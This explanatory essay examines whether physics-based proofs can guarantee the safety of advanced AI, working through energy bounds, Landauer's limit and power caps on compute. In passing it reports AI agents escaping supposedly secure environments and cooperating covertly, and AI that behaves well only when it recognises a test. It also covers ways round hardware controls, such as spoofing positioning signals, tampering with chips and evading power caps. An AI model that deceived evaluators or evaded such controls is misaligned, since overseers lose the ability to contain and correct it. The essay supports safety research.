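# Whether proofs based on physics can guarantee the behavior of advanced AI

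## What a safety proof based on physics claims to show

A safety proof based on physics is a mathematical argument that uses laws of physics, among other premises, to show that a machine cannot cause some stated harm, whatever the artificial intelligence (AI) controlling it tries to do. Engineers have long made similar calculations for bridges and boilers. The proposal to apply this method to AI systems that may be smarter than their makers is recent, and researchers disagree about how much such a proof could guarantee.

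The best-known version is *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, founder of the research company Beneficial AI Research. They argued that the only sure way to control artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human ability at all kinds of tasks) is to build hardware and software that provably meet requirements set by humans. In their scheme, a DNA synthesis machine would not run, and a drone would not fly, until secure hardware had checked a proof that the planned action was safe. They reasoned that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something impossible. In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk that December, Tegmark (2023) stated the aim more strongly, saying that the harm itself should be impossible under the laws of physics. In the seminar abstract *Provable AI Safety*,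 Omohundro (2024) named physical law and mathematical proof as the only two guaranteed principles for constraining powerful AI.

Critics answer that physical laws forbid very little of what an agent might choose to do. A robot arm can hand someone a cup or throw it at them, and both motions conserve energy.

### Why the idea appeals

Most work on AI safety tries either to shape what a system aims at or to test what it does. Both approaches have problems if the system may be hostile. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and a system that recognises a test can behave well during it. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, holds that testing cannot rule out important classes of problems. Tegmark and Omohundro say the same of evaluations in general, and add that an adversary can fabricate the evidence people base their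 trust on.

Current AI consists mostly of neural networks, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can yet tell by inspecting those numbers what a network will do next. A proof about the machinery around the AI avoids this difficulty because it holds whatever the network's aims are.

The worry about hostile or at least uncooperative systems has also become more concrete since 2023. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet and hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. People had believed those environments were secure without having a proof. Tegmark said in the 2023 talk that "trying is not enough" against a superintelligent adversary.

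However, Tegmark ended the same talk with a milder proposal, that the law should forbid general AI without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds, much as it forbids selling a drug with no figures on its side effects. A figure for the probability of harm would be very useful, but it is a much weaker claim than a proof that harm is impossible.

### Five terms

Here, a *constraint* is a law that every physical process obeys, whatever its details. Conservation of energy is the standard example. A dropped rubber ball never bounces back above the height it fell from, whatever kind of rubber it is made of. A *closed system* exchanges no energy or matter with its surroundings. No real object is perfectly closed, but a sealed vacuum flask of soup comes close for an hour or so.

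A *dynamical model* describes how a particular system changes from one state to the next. For example, soup in an open bowl cools each minute by an amount roughly proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's. To use that rule, a cook needs the constant of proportionality for that bowl in that kitchen, which does not follow from conservation of energy.

In online comments from 2024, Omohundro gave an example of how models and constraints work together. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k obeys the equation m d²x/dt² = −kx, where x is the distance from the resting point. One can simulate the motion step by step, but one can also prove from the equation that the total energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is the speed, never changes. Since neither term can be negative, one knows without computing the path that x can never exceed √(2E/k).

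The limit assumes that nothing adds energy to the system. A child who pumps a playground swing adds energy from her muscles, so the swing climbs higher without breaking any law of physics. An AI that controls a motor can also add energy.

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. A taxi driver has one for choosing routes, and the passenger may not know it. A *worst-case guarantee* is a statement that holds for every policy the agent might follow, including a hostile one. Suppose the taxi's tank holds 40 litres and the car burns at least 5 litres per 100 kilometres. Then the taxi cannot travel more than 800 kilometres without refuelling, whatever policy the driver follows. The passenger still can't tell from this limit where the taxi will go within those 800 kilometres.

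Statistics about typical drivers would be more informative, but a driver who had read them could still act differently. Omohundro makes a similar distinction. He considers ordinary probability enough for uncertain events that an adversary cannot affect, but says it can mislead when the adversary can influence something that only looks random.

### The form of the argument

Underneath the differences in subject, every proof of this type has one form:

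laws of physics + facts about the device and its surroundings + an adversary class ⇒ a property

The adversary class is the set of attackers, with stated means and access, that the proof is meant to hold against. The formula means that whatever policy an attacker in the class follows, every course of events compatible with the laws and the facts has the property. In the taxi example, the law is conservation of energy, the facts are the size of the tank and the rate of fuel consumption, and the adversary class contains drivers who can steer as they like but cannot bring spare fuel. The property is that the car stays within 800 kilometres.

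The figure of 5 litres is the weak assumption, because the car burns less on a long descent. The proof therefore also needs a fact about the terrain, which somebody has to check.

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a proof needs these ingredients, and they ask for precise formal models of the hardware, of what an adversary can do, and of which outcomes are unacceptable. Omohundro speaks of adversaries "in a specified class" who cannot break specified criteria, and describes what happens when the class is too narrow. Mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but if an attacker can interfere with the manufacture of the beams, those models no longer describe the beams in the building. The laws of physics still hold and the derivation is still valid, but the conclusion may be false because the proof relied on a false assumption about the beams.

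Only the step from premises to conclusion is mathematically certain. The facts about the device have to come from measurement, and the adversary class depends on someone's judgement about future enemies. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper both men co-wrote with a larger group, divides the work differently, into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, but its guarantee is also explicitly relative to the world model.

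### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Talk of physically impossible harm can slide between three statements:

- The law cannot be broken.
- The device cannot break its rule.
- The AI will behave well.

The law of energy conservation is about as well established as anything in science, but it holds equally for pacemakers and bombs. A bomb conserves energy even as it explodes, so this law alone is not enough to tell safe machines from dangerous ones.

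The claim about the device concerns a manufactured object, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example of a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key. A lock that can be picked with a bent wire breaks this rule without breaking any law of physics. A proof that the lock follows the rule therefore also needs the shape of the pins, the strength of the metal, and a list of the tools a burglar may bring. Even then, the rule might be a poor one. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros for 15 years, so a mechanism using it could have followed its rule perfectly and still provided very little protection.

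The proposal is designed so that nobody has to show that the AI's own policy is good. Omohundro would leave the complex AI unexamined and require it to produce a program or control policy together with a proof that this output meets the safety requirements. Output without a proof would not be allowed to control anything dangerous. The AI could still be malicious, and it could still do any harm that the requirements don't cover. Persuasion is the obvious example, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect AI to be able to manipulate, bribe and blackmail people.

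Some researchers build physics into the AI itself by penalising a robot's neural network during training whenever its predictions violate the known equations of motion. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that such training shifts a model's average behavior but does not guarantee that any single output obeys the equations. For that guarantee, engineers need an enforcement mechanism outside the model, however well the model has learned physics.

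### An analogy with physical law

The 2023 proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro ties the device's rule to the laws of physics less closely than the talk of impossibility suggests. They write that, for software, the guarantees of provably compliant hardware (a physical device proved to meet a formal specification) are "analogous to immutable laws of physics". In their comparison, such hardware could no more run forbidden code than the universe could run a perpetual motion machine.

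The qualification about software matters because the chip is a program's whole environment, so a program confined to a perfect chip has no way around it. A person might get around it by drilling into the chip, heating it, or tampering with it at the factory.

A derivation from physics would have to start with the electrical behavior of the circuit, bound the error that engineers make when they treat the circuit as an ideal digital computer, and then show that no disturbance within the attacker's means can make it run forbidden code. Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding such errors among their open challenge problems, along with proving that a device would detect every physically possible attack. They also grant that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any piece of hardware. Their statement that breaking a provable contract would be "provably physically impossible" therefore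 describes hardware that their paper leaves for others to invent. *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a 2024 post by Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, aims for something closer to a real derivation. It calls for formal methods that start from mathematical physics, and describes replacing today's insecure hardware as a much larger project than replacing the software.

An opponent can use the same image. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into premises and conclusions, reconstructs the case of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that complex software has never stayed free of bugs indefinitely and that a system able to rewrite itself can store parts of its code elsewhere. These are serious reasons, but they are not physical laws. Perpetual motion machines fail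 because they would violate conservation of energy or the second law of thermodynamics. Neither side has named a law that a leaky chip or a permanently safe AI would violate.

### What the two authors say now

Tegmark's emphasis has moved from physical devices to programs. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025), a second talk by that title, mentions neither the laws of physics nor secure hardware. Tegmark proposes that people stop planning to deploy the most powerful neural networks at all and instead use them to discover algorithms. The networks would then write out what they have learned as ordinary software, with a proof that it meets a human-written specification. Tegmark remarks that if a brilliant colleague found a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, one would ask for the code and verify it rather than put the colleague at the controls.

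*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Tegmark, tested how often language models can write such verified programs. A successful proof there shows that code matches a specification, and no physical law is among its premises. Tegmark (2026) takes the same approach in the abstract of *Neural network interpretability*, a September talk. His public tone has meanwhile grown more urgent. According to the headline of L'Italiano's *«L’Ai è già fuori controllo»* (2026), about an interview with Corriere della Sera, he warns that AI is already out of control and that the world must intervene. None of this retracts the aim of 2023, though the work toward it now relies mainly on software.

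Omohundro still proposes gatekeeping hardware but has become more explicit about its limits. The 2025 essay *Regulating AGI* treats physics as one of several disciplines, alongside engineering and economics, whose mathematics can express safety rules. It concedes that someone with physical access to a chip can probe and alter it with tools such as electron microscopes. Its remedies include guards and fences around data centers, and designs in which only some of the hardware has to be trustworthy. Guards and fences are a sensible precaution because they limit who can reach the chips, but they don't provide the guarantee that a law of nature would.

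David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has turned from formal verification to a different approach to alignment, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*.

### Questions to put to a proof

A first question to ask about a safety proof based on physics is which quantity it bounds. Physics sets limits on quantities such as energy, speed and heat, but not on acts such as releasing a dangerous virus. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) derives a minimum physical cost for irreversible information processing and sketches an approach to AI safety that limits, among other things, entropy production (roughly, the rate at which a system degrades useful energy into waste heat). But Fagan also points out that flipping a single bit can set off a large automated action. A tight limit on an AI's waste heat would not rule out such a flip.

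The next things to check are how tight the bound is and then what harm it is supposed to prevent. The taxi's 800-kilometre limit might reassure someone who fears that the car will cross a continent, but not someone who fears that it will hit a pedestrian in the next street. Judging whether a bound is tight enough requires a harm threshold, meaning the value of the bounded quantity above which injury or damage begins, and some harms have no such threshold. The premises come last only because auditing them is of little use if the bound would not prevent the harm even if it were true.

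Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a "geofenced" AI, whose hardware would contain a rule about where it may operate and a satellite-positioning module to measure where it is. They write that this could provably guarantee non-proliferation. The bounded quantity is the chip's position, which a good receiver can measure to within a few metres. That bound is about right for preventing someone from shipping the chip to a forbidden country and switching it on there, but it is irrelevant if people in that country use the AI over a network, because the chip never moves. The guarantee also rests on the premise that the receiver is receiving signals from real satellites. A transmitter that imitates them can give it a false position, and Tegmark and Omohundro list provably valid sensors as another unsolved problem.

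## Deriving a bound from energy conservation and seeing what it leaves open

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that derives guarantees by deduction from fully specified rules. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules a computer program would struggle to get accurate enough models and data. A commenter on the post made a related point, that nobody can predict a complex system far ahead. Omohundro replied with the example of a weight on a spring, whose conserved energy limits its behavior "arbitrarily far into the future".

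The commenter doubted that neural networks allow any such simplification. Omohundro answered that one can constrain an agent without predicting it. Elsewhere in his comments, he accepts that trying to bound the behavior of complex networks such as transformers, the type behind today's chatbots, may not be fruitful. He wants to bound the machinery that the network controls, so his case does not depend on finding something like the spring's energy inside the network. Whether one can get such bounds depends on how much one has to know about the machinery first. The spring is simple enough to check line by line how much its bound requires one to know.

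### A bound that outlasts prediction

To see why the energy stays constant, start from the equation of motion, m d²x/dt² = −kx, multiply both sides by the speed v = dx/dt and collect the terms on the left:

m v (dv/dt) + k x v = 0

The left side is exactly the rate at which ½mv² + ½kx² changes. That rate is zero, so the total energy E never changes. The limit on position, |x| ≤ √(2E/k), follows as before, and the same reasoning limits the speed:

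½mv² ≤ E, so |v| ≤ √(2E/m)

With m = 1 kg, k = 100 N/m and E = 2 J, the weight never gets more than 0.2 m from its resting point and never moves faster than 2 m/s. These bounds are as tight as possible, because the weight reaches 0.2 m at each end of its swing and 2 m/s each time it passes through the middle.

Suppose an engineer has measured the stiffness slightly wrong, and the true value is 99 N/m. One full swing takes 2π√(m/k), about 0.63 seconds, and the engineer's figure is off by half a per cent. After 100 swings, or roughly a minute, the forecast is off by half a swing, so it puts the weight at the left end when it is actually at the right. The bound, however, shifts only from 20.0 cm to 20.1 cm, and it stays there for as long as the spring lasts. It also remains valid if the weight loses energy to air friction, because the argument only requires that the energy never rise.

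For mechanical systems this is a fair answer to the complaint about prediction, and some evidence suggests it extends to messier cases. The American Physical Society reported on work by Israeli and Goldenfeld with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state step by step according to a fixed rule. Some automata are computationally irreducible, meaning that no shortcut gives their later state faster than running them. The two researchers replaced several cells with a single cell and devised a new rule to produce the same long-term behavior at low resolution. For some automata, the coarse version behaved simply and predictably even though the original did not.

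However, the result holds only for some rules, and the researchers knew the automata's rules in full from the start. The grid also contained no hostile agent trying to make the coarse description fail.

The commenter's doubt about neural networks also has support. Beckage and co-authors (2012) argue that physical systems tend to be more predictable than living ones because fewer and less complex processes drive them, and that the approximate laws of physics seem much more useful for prediction than those of biology or human society. An AI agent that deals with people all day probably belongs in the less predictable group, but energy bounds apply to that group too. Nobody can forecast the path of a dog loose in a park, but one could calculate, from the energy in its last meal and its body fat, a height it cannot climb before it eats again.

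### What the derivation took from the spring

The bound depends on a dynamical model of this spring as well as on energy conservation, because its formula contains k, which came from the equation of motion. Without the spring, the same weight with the same 2 J would move in a straight line at 2 m/s for as long as nothing got in its way. Energy would still be conserved, but x would have no limit.

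More generally, let V(x) be the weight's potential energy at position x. Conservation of energy confines the weight to positions where V(x) is at most its total energy E, so finding those positions requires knowing V. Given E, the speed limit requires only the mass and the assumption that V never drops below zero. But if the weight falls into a hole in the floor, V becomes negative and the weight ends up moving faster than 2 m/s.

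Omohundro openly began from the dynamical equation, but the example gives less support than it might appear to for the idea that the laws of physics alone make a harm impossible. The weight stays within 20 cm because of the spring, which someone could cut.

### The same calculation for a drone

Consider a drone with a mass of 2 kg and a 100 watt-hour battery. One watt-hour is 3,600 J, so the battery holds 360 kJ. If all of it went into motion, the drone would reach

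v = √(2 × 360,000 / 2) = 600 m/s,

which is well above the speed of sound. If all of it went into height, with g = 9.8 m/s² for gravity, the drone would climb

h = 360,000 / (2 × 9.8) ≈ 18,000 m,

or about twice the height of Mount Everest. An ordinary drone can do neither, because of air resistance and the limits of its propellers. But those are facts about the drone and the air, and someone who reasons from energy alone is not entitled to them.

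At 20 m/s the drone has ½ × 2 × 20² = 400 J of kinetic energy. A 2 kg hammer has about that much after falling 20 metres, and it can injure someone badly. The battery holds 900 times as much energy, so the energy bound is true but far too loose to rule out the accident that people worry about.

A battery small enough to rule out the collision is too small for a useful drone. If hovering takes 200 W, 400 J keeps the drone in the air for two seconds. Limiting energy or force is more promising for machines that need little of either to do their work, such as some robots that share a workspace with people.

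The figure of 360 kJ is the electrical energy that the battery delivers in normal use, not a limit set by a law of physics. If the cells catch fire, the electrolyte and casing also burn with oxygen from the air and give off additional heat. And by Einstein's formula E = mc², 2 kg of any matter amounts to 1.8 × 10¹⁷ J, which is 500 billion times the 360 kJ. Other facts about matter, not energy conservation, prevent the release of that energy. A calculation that starts from 360 kJ therefore rests on an assumption about which stores of energy the agent can tap.

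### Energy from outside

The spring bound lasted forever because no energy came in. For a drone in the open air, the correct statement is

E(t) ≤ E₀ + W(t),

where E₀ is the energy at the start and W(t) is all the energy that has entered from outside by time t. In a closed system W is zero. Otherwise the proof needs a limit on W, and somebody has to get that limit by studying the surroundings.

Wind can add energy. A drone flying at 20 m/s through air that is moving at 15 m/s in the same direction travels over the ground at 35 m/s. Relative to a person standing on the ground, it has 1,225 J of kinetic energy, about three times the earlier figure, with no extra drain on the battery. Height can also add energy. If someone carries the drone up a 120-metre tower and drops it with the battery empty, it can reach the ground with up to about 2,350 J, minus losses to air resistance. The person or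 lift that raised the drone supplied that energy.

Recharging weakens the argument more, because it can continue indefinitely. A solar panel that delivers 20 W adds 72 kJ an hour, enough to fill the 360 kJ battery every five hours. Given enough time, an agent that can keep recharging, whether from a panel or a power socket, can use any amount of energy, so the limits on total distance and total work no longer hold. The limit on speed still holds on level ground and in still air, because the battery can store only 360 kJ at a time.

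Widening the boundary to include the air and the charger brings the premise closer to true but makes the bound much looser. A cubic kilometre of air moving at 10 m/s has about 60 billion joules of kinetic energy, equal to roughly 170,000 battery charges.

### Why conservation laws hold whatever the details

The same law applies to springs, drones and dogs, and the usual explanation for this comes from the mathematician Emmy Noether. *Colloquium* (2019), an article on the first hundred years of her theorem, states it in terms of the Lagrangian. This is a function L from which one can derive a system's equations of motion. For the weight on the spring it is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, L = ½mv² − ½kx². Noether's theorem links a conservation law to every continuous symmetry of the Lagrangian, that is, to every smooth change that leaves its form as it was. Conservation of energy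 corresponds to a shift in time. It follows from the idea that the laws of nature are the same at every moment. In symbols,

dE/dt = −∂L/∂t,

where the right-hand side measures how far L itself changes with time, apart from the motion of the weight. If L doesn't change, E doesn't either.

We can use this result if we know that L does not depend on time, even if we know almost nothing else about the forces at work. But we learn only that some quantity E stays constant. Without knowing L, we cannot tell how E depends on positions and speeds, or which positions its conservation rules out.

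The formula also shows how an agent could exceed the bound. Suppose the agent has a motor that changes the spring's stiffness, k. L then depends on time, and the energy of the weight changes at the rate ½x²(dk/dt). Suppose also that the agent doubles k from 100 to 200 N/m whenever the weight is at the end of its swing, and halves it again as the weight passes through the middle. The doubling at 0.2 m raises the energy from 2 J to 4 J. The halving removes no energy, because x is zero at that moment. The next swing reaches 0.28 m, and after four such rounds the weight swings out to 0.8 m, four times the proven limit. The laws of nature stay the same throughout. The motor supplies the added energy, and the total energy, including that of the motor's battery, does not change.

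Physicists and philosophers have long disputed how fundamental conservation laws are. The physicist Eugene Wigner placed symmetry principles a level above the laws of nature because they bring order to the laws, as the laws do to events. The philosopher Marc Lange asks whether a conservation law is a constraint or a coincidence. If it is a coincidence, gravity and electromagnetism both happen to conserve energy, but for no common reason. If it is a constraint, energy would have been conserved even if the forces had been different.

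This is relevant to very capable AI, which might discover a force that physicists have missed. On the coincidence view, there is no particular reason to expect the new force to conserve energy.

Philosophers have not settled the matter. *Do symmetries "explain" conservation laws?* (2020) notes Lange's argument that symmetry principles have a stronger kind of necessity than conservation laws, and points to what it calls a hard-hitting critique. It adds that even if physicists found certain equations by assuming a symmetry or a conservation law, that history does not establish which explains which. It is also hard to decide by experiment, because the two views agree about every force that anyone has tested. Omohundro relies on the experimental record, and says that every experiment ever conducted has borne out energy conservation, locality and the basic symmetries of space and time. That record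 is surely enough to justify relying on energy conservation for a drone or a chip, even without a theory of natural necessity.

The symmetries also help explain why such laws make poor safety rules. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) uses "constraint" for any restriction that a system satisfies, and "law" only for a restriction that stays the same under all the system's symmetries. One of its examples is a restriction that ties the state at one particular point in space and time to the state at another. Shifting everything by a fixed distance produces a different restriction, so the original is a constraint but not a law.

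By this standard, "the drone never flies over the primary school" cannot be a law in a world where physics is the same everywhere, because it singles out a place. Many safety rules similarly protect a particular building or patient. A rule such as "no drone ever hits a human being" names nothing in particular, so it would stay the same under a shift in space or time. But drones do hit people, and the rule can become true only if somebody builds drones that follow it.

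### Policies and outcomes

The critics' main objection can now take the form of a short argument:

1. Whatever follows from a constraint alone is true of every policy that is compatible with the constraint.
2. Every policy that a physical machine can carry out, good or bad, is compatible with conservation of energy.
3. Therefore, whatever follows from conservation of energy alone is true of good and bad policies alike, and no one can use it to tell them apart.

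The argument looks sound. The first premise only states what "follows from" means. The second is hard to deny, since no machine could carry out a policy that violated energy conservation. Omohundro writes that the laws of physics provide "an absolute constraint on the behavior of AIs". A critic can fully agree, because an absolute constraint can still exclude nothing that anyone was planning to do.

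Messages are the clearest case. Suppose a hospital computer can send an infusion pump either "dose 10 mg" or "dose 90 mg". The two messages have the same length and differ by a single bit in standard ASCII. They take the same or nearly the same energy to send, and any difference is unrelated to the drug's effect on the patient. Physics limits how many messages the computer can process with a given supply of energy, but within that limit it can send either one.

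A small signal can also release a large store of energy that was there already. Pressing a button with a force of 1 newton over 2 millimetres takes 2 thousandths of a joule. If the button opens the gates of a reservoir with a million cubic metres of water 50 metres above a valley, the water can release 490 billion joules on its way down. Energy conservation holds at every step, because rain or pumps had put the energy there beforehand. In general,

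energy released ≤ energy of the trigger + energy already stored,

and a cap on the agent's own energy affects only the first term on the right. To bound the second, one would have to list every store of energy that the agent can set off. In a locked and nearly empty room this is feasible. For an AI with an internet connection the list would include power stations and fuel depots. It would also include people, who may do what a message asks of them and who bring their own energy to the task.

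Defenders of physical bounds can fairly reply that a guarantee concerns outcomes, and that one can sometimes rule out an outcome without telling policies apart. In the example of the weight on the spring, with k fixed at 100 N/m, suppose a hostile agent chooses where the weight starts and how hard to push it, then lets go. The total energy can be at most 2 J. If a wine glass stands 25 cm from the resting point, no choice the agent makes can break it, and the proof shows this without distinguishing malicious choices from kind ones. If the glass stands at 15 cm instead, the bound still holds but no longer protects the glass, because some choices break it and others don't.

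More generally, let R be the set of outcomes that the bound allows and H the set of harmful outcomes. The bound rules out harm if R and H share no members. If they overlap, we need more information, preferably about the machine rather than the agent's habits, since a hostile agent can change those. We can use a model of the machine to shrink R, provided the smaller set still contains every outcome the machine can produce.

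What the critic objects to is therefore a strength as well as a weakness. The proof about the glass doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so the agent gains nothing by being clever or hiding its plans. Omohundro wants this kind of guarantee for the most secure infrastructure. He says one would show that a property holds against any agent that obeys the laws of physics, up to the most powerful AI.

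The reply's usefulness depends on how often H really lies outside R. The drone example includes one such case. Lifting 2 kg to the height of the International Space Station, about 400 km, takes around 7.4 million joules, some 20 times what the battery holds. The station is therefore safe from this drone on a single charge, even with a superintelligent pilot. But people in the street below are well within the range the bound allows, so it does not protect them.

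Omohundro proposes a more serious use. He thinks present-day physics can put bounds on the time and energy an AI would need to create conditions in which current theories might fail, for example by making a black hole. The total amount of energy is not always the obstacle. He mentions a cosmic-ray particle, detected in 1991, with an energy of 3.2 × 10²⁰ electron volts. That is far more than an accelerator can give a particle, but it is only 51 J, and the drone's battery holds 7,000 times as much. The difficulty is getting 51 J into a single particle. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, with its 27 kilometres of superconducting magnets, produces proton collisions of about two millionths of a joule. A bound that excluded such particles would have to limit how far an agent can concentrate energy, and deriving it would require knowing what kinds of accelerator the agent could build.

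## Physical limits on computation and communication

A hospital computer can order either a safe dose or a deadly one without violating conservation of energy. Other physical laws might still limit how much an AI can compute before it sends a message and how much information it can send. Physicists and engineers have derived several such limits. Real machines come very close to some of them and are very far from others.

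### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat:

E ≥ kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings that take up the heat, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, a warm room, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J. One megawatt therefore pays for at most

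10⁶ / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ erasures a second.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd explains why erasing a bit produces heat. The laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. It can go into another bit, which only moves it, or into the random motion of molecules, where it becomes heat. Ordinary chips routinely lose information this way. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. When the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, so they can't be recovered from the output.

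Cooling the computer does not reduce the minimum total energy per erasure, even though the bound depends on T. At 30 K, each erasure takes a tenth as much energy as at 300 K, but an ideal refrigerator needs nine joules of work to move one joule of heat from 30 K to a room at 300 K, so the total is the same.

Current chips use far more energy than this. According to the chipmaker NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data center with 40,000 of its Rubin processors, which are now in full production, can perform 7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That is 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ J per operation, including cooling and networking, or 50 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. This comparison overstates the gap, because one multiplication erases many bits. If it erases 100, it still uses 500,000 times the minimum.

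Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much of this gap engineers could close with today's type of chip. A transistor operating at Landauer's limit would make constant errors, and reliable storage takes perhaps 10 to 100 times more energy. Even a circuit with very few transistors has to switch about 30 of them to multiply two 4-bit numbers. Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy, probably more than the switching itself in modern chips. Their central estimate for the best possible chip is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, the leading chip when they wrote. They say this estimate could easily be off by a factor of five in either direction.

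### How reversible computing avoids the cost

Landauer's bound applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so one can always recover the input from the output, and the bound does not require the gate to give off heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any computation using only steps of this kind.

The Toffoli gate computes without erasing information. It takes three bits, leaves the first two alone, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original three bits. A long computation built from such gates fills the memory with intermediate results. To clear them without erasing information, the computer copies out the answer and then runs all its steps backwards.

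As Lloyd describes it, the machine takes energy from a battery for each operation and returns it afterwards. But real machines make errors, and erasing those errors dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit. Landauer's bound therefore limits how many errors a computer can correct with a given amount of power, so an operator whose machine makes fewer errors can compute more.

Lloyd reports that existing reversible circuits give off considerably less heat than conventional ones, but they are still a long way from replacing ordinary processors. Ho and colleagues leave them out of their estimate because designers would have to rebuild chips substantially to use them. Leaving them out is sensible for a forecast, but a worst-case guarantee would have to state as a premise that the adversary has no efficient reversible computer.

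### The ultimate speed of a computer

Quantum mechanics sets a speed limit that covers reversible computers as well. In a quantum system, two states are perfectly distinguishable only if they are what physicists call orthogonal. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that an isolated system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least

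t = h / 4E

to get from one state to an orthogonal one, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Over a long sequence of distinct states the best sustained rate is half as fast, 2E/h per second. Each extra joule therefore adds at most about 3 × 10³³ operations a second.

Lloyd applied the faster rate, 4E/h, to a computer with a mass of 1 kg. Its energy is 9 × 10¹⁶ J (from E = mc²), so the rate is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt data center performs roughly 10⁻³⁰ times that many.

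To reach the limit, the computer would have to convert all its matter into energy and keep the result under perfect control. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Removing its errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. He also considers a less extreme version in which every atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter stores a bit, and arrives at 10⁴⁰ operations a second, which is also too high a limit to be of use to a regulator.

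The bound is loose mostly because it counts all of a machine's mass-energy, mc². Lloyd points out that small quantum computers already run at the Margolus-Levitin speed if one counts only the energy that drives their logic gates, and *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) says the same of quantum computers generally. A tighter bound for a particular machine therefore requires knowing how much of its energy is used for computing, which depends on its design.

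The limit may not follow from energy alone. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, constructed theoretical systems whose computing speed grows without limit relative to their energy. The theorem about orthogonal states still stands, but Jordan disputes the common reading of it, that every step of a computation takes at least the minimum time it gives. He argues that a real speed limit also needs assumptions about how densely matter can hold information and how fast information can travel. Those assumptions may well be true, but a proof would have to list them as additional premises.

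### A cap that depends on existing chips

A useful limit on computation comes from a simpler formula:

C ≤ P × η

C is the number of operations per second, P is the electrical power and η (eta) is the number of operations per joule that the best available chip achieves. Energy conservation is still a premise, since the chips cannot use more energy than they receive. But the value of η comes from engineering, and it changes.

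Suppose a law limits the processors at one site to 10 MW to prevent anyone from completing a training run of 10²⁶ operations there in less than about 80 days. The drafters use the efficiency η of the H100, which Ho and colleagues put at 1.4 × 10¹² sixteen-bit operations per joule. At that efficiency, the site can perform at most 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and the run takes 83 days even if every chip runs at full capacity.

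Then the operator installs Rubin processors. Each performs 4 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives early guidance of roughly 1.8 kW per processor, so η rises to 2.2 × 10¹². The research group behind Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. If that continued for five years from Rubin, η would grow another 5.4-fold. The same 10 MW would then allow the following:

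| Chips | 16-bit operations per joule | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 83 days |
| Rubin | 2.2 × 10¹² | 52 days |
| Rubin plus five years at 40% a year | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 10 days |
| Estimated limit of ordinary chips | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 10 hours |

The drafters could instead base the cap on the last row, which would keep it effective for much longer. They would then have to limit the site to about 50 kW to keep the run above 80 days. At today's efficiency, that limit would shut down much harmless computing.

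There are two quicker ways around the cap. One is to use a more efficient chip than the drafters had in mind. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Epoch AI, October 2024) listed a Meta chip at up to 2.1 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, 1.5 times the H100's figure. For a worst-case guarantee, η has to cover the most efficient chip that anyone in the adversary class owns, including unannounced ones. The other way is to use numbers with fewer bits. By NVIDIA's figures, a Rubin processor does almost nine times as many operations per second in a 4-bit format meant for training as it does with 16-bit numbers. The law therefore has to specify the number format or count operations in a way that allows for it.

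Even so, a power cap would stop what has been the main source of growth in the largest data centers, which is drawing more electricity. Epoch AI also reports that the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. That is growth by a factor of 2.3 a year, compared with 1.4 for efficiency.

### More capability from the same computation

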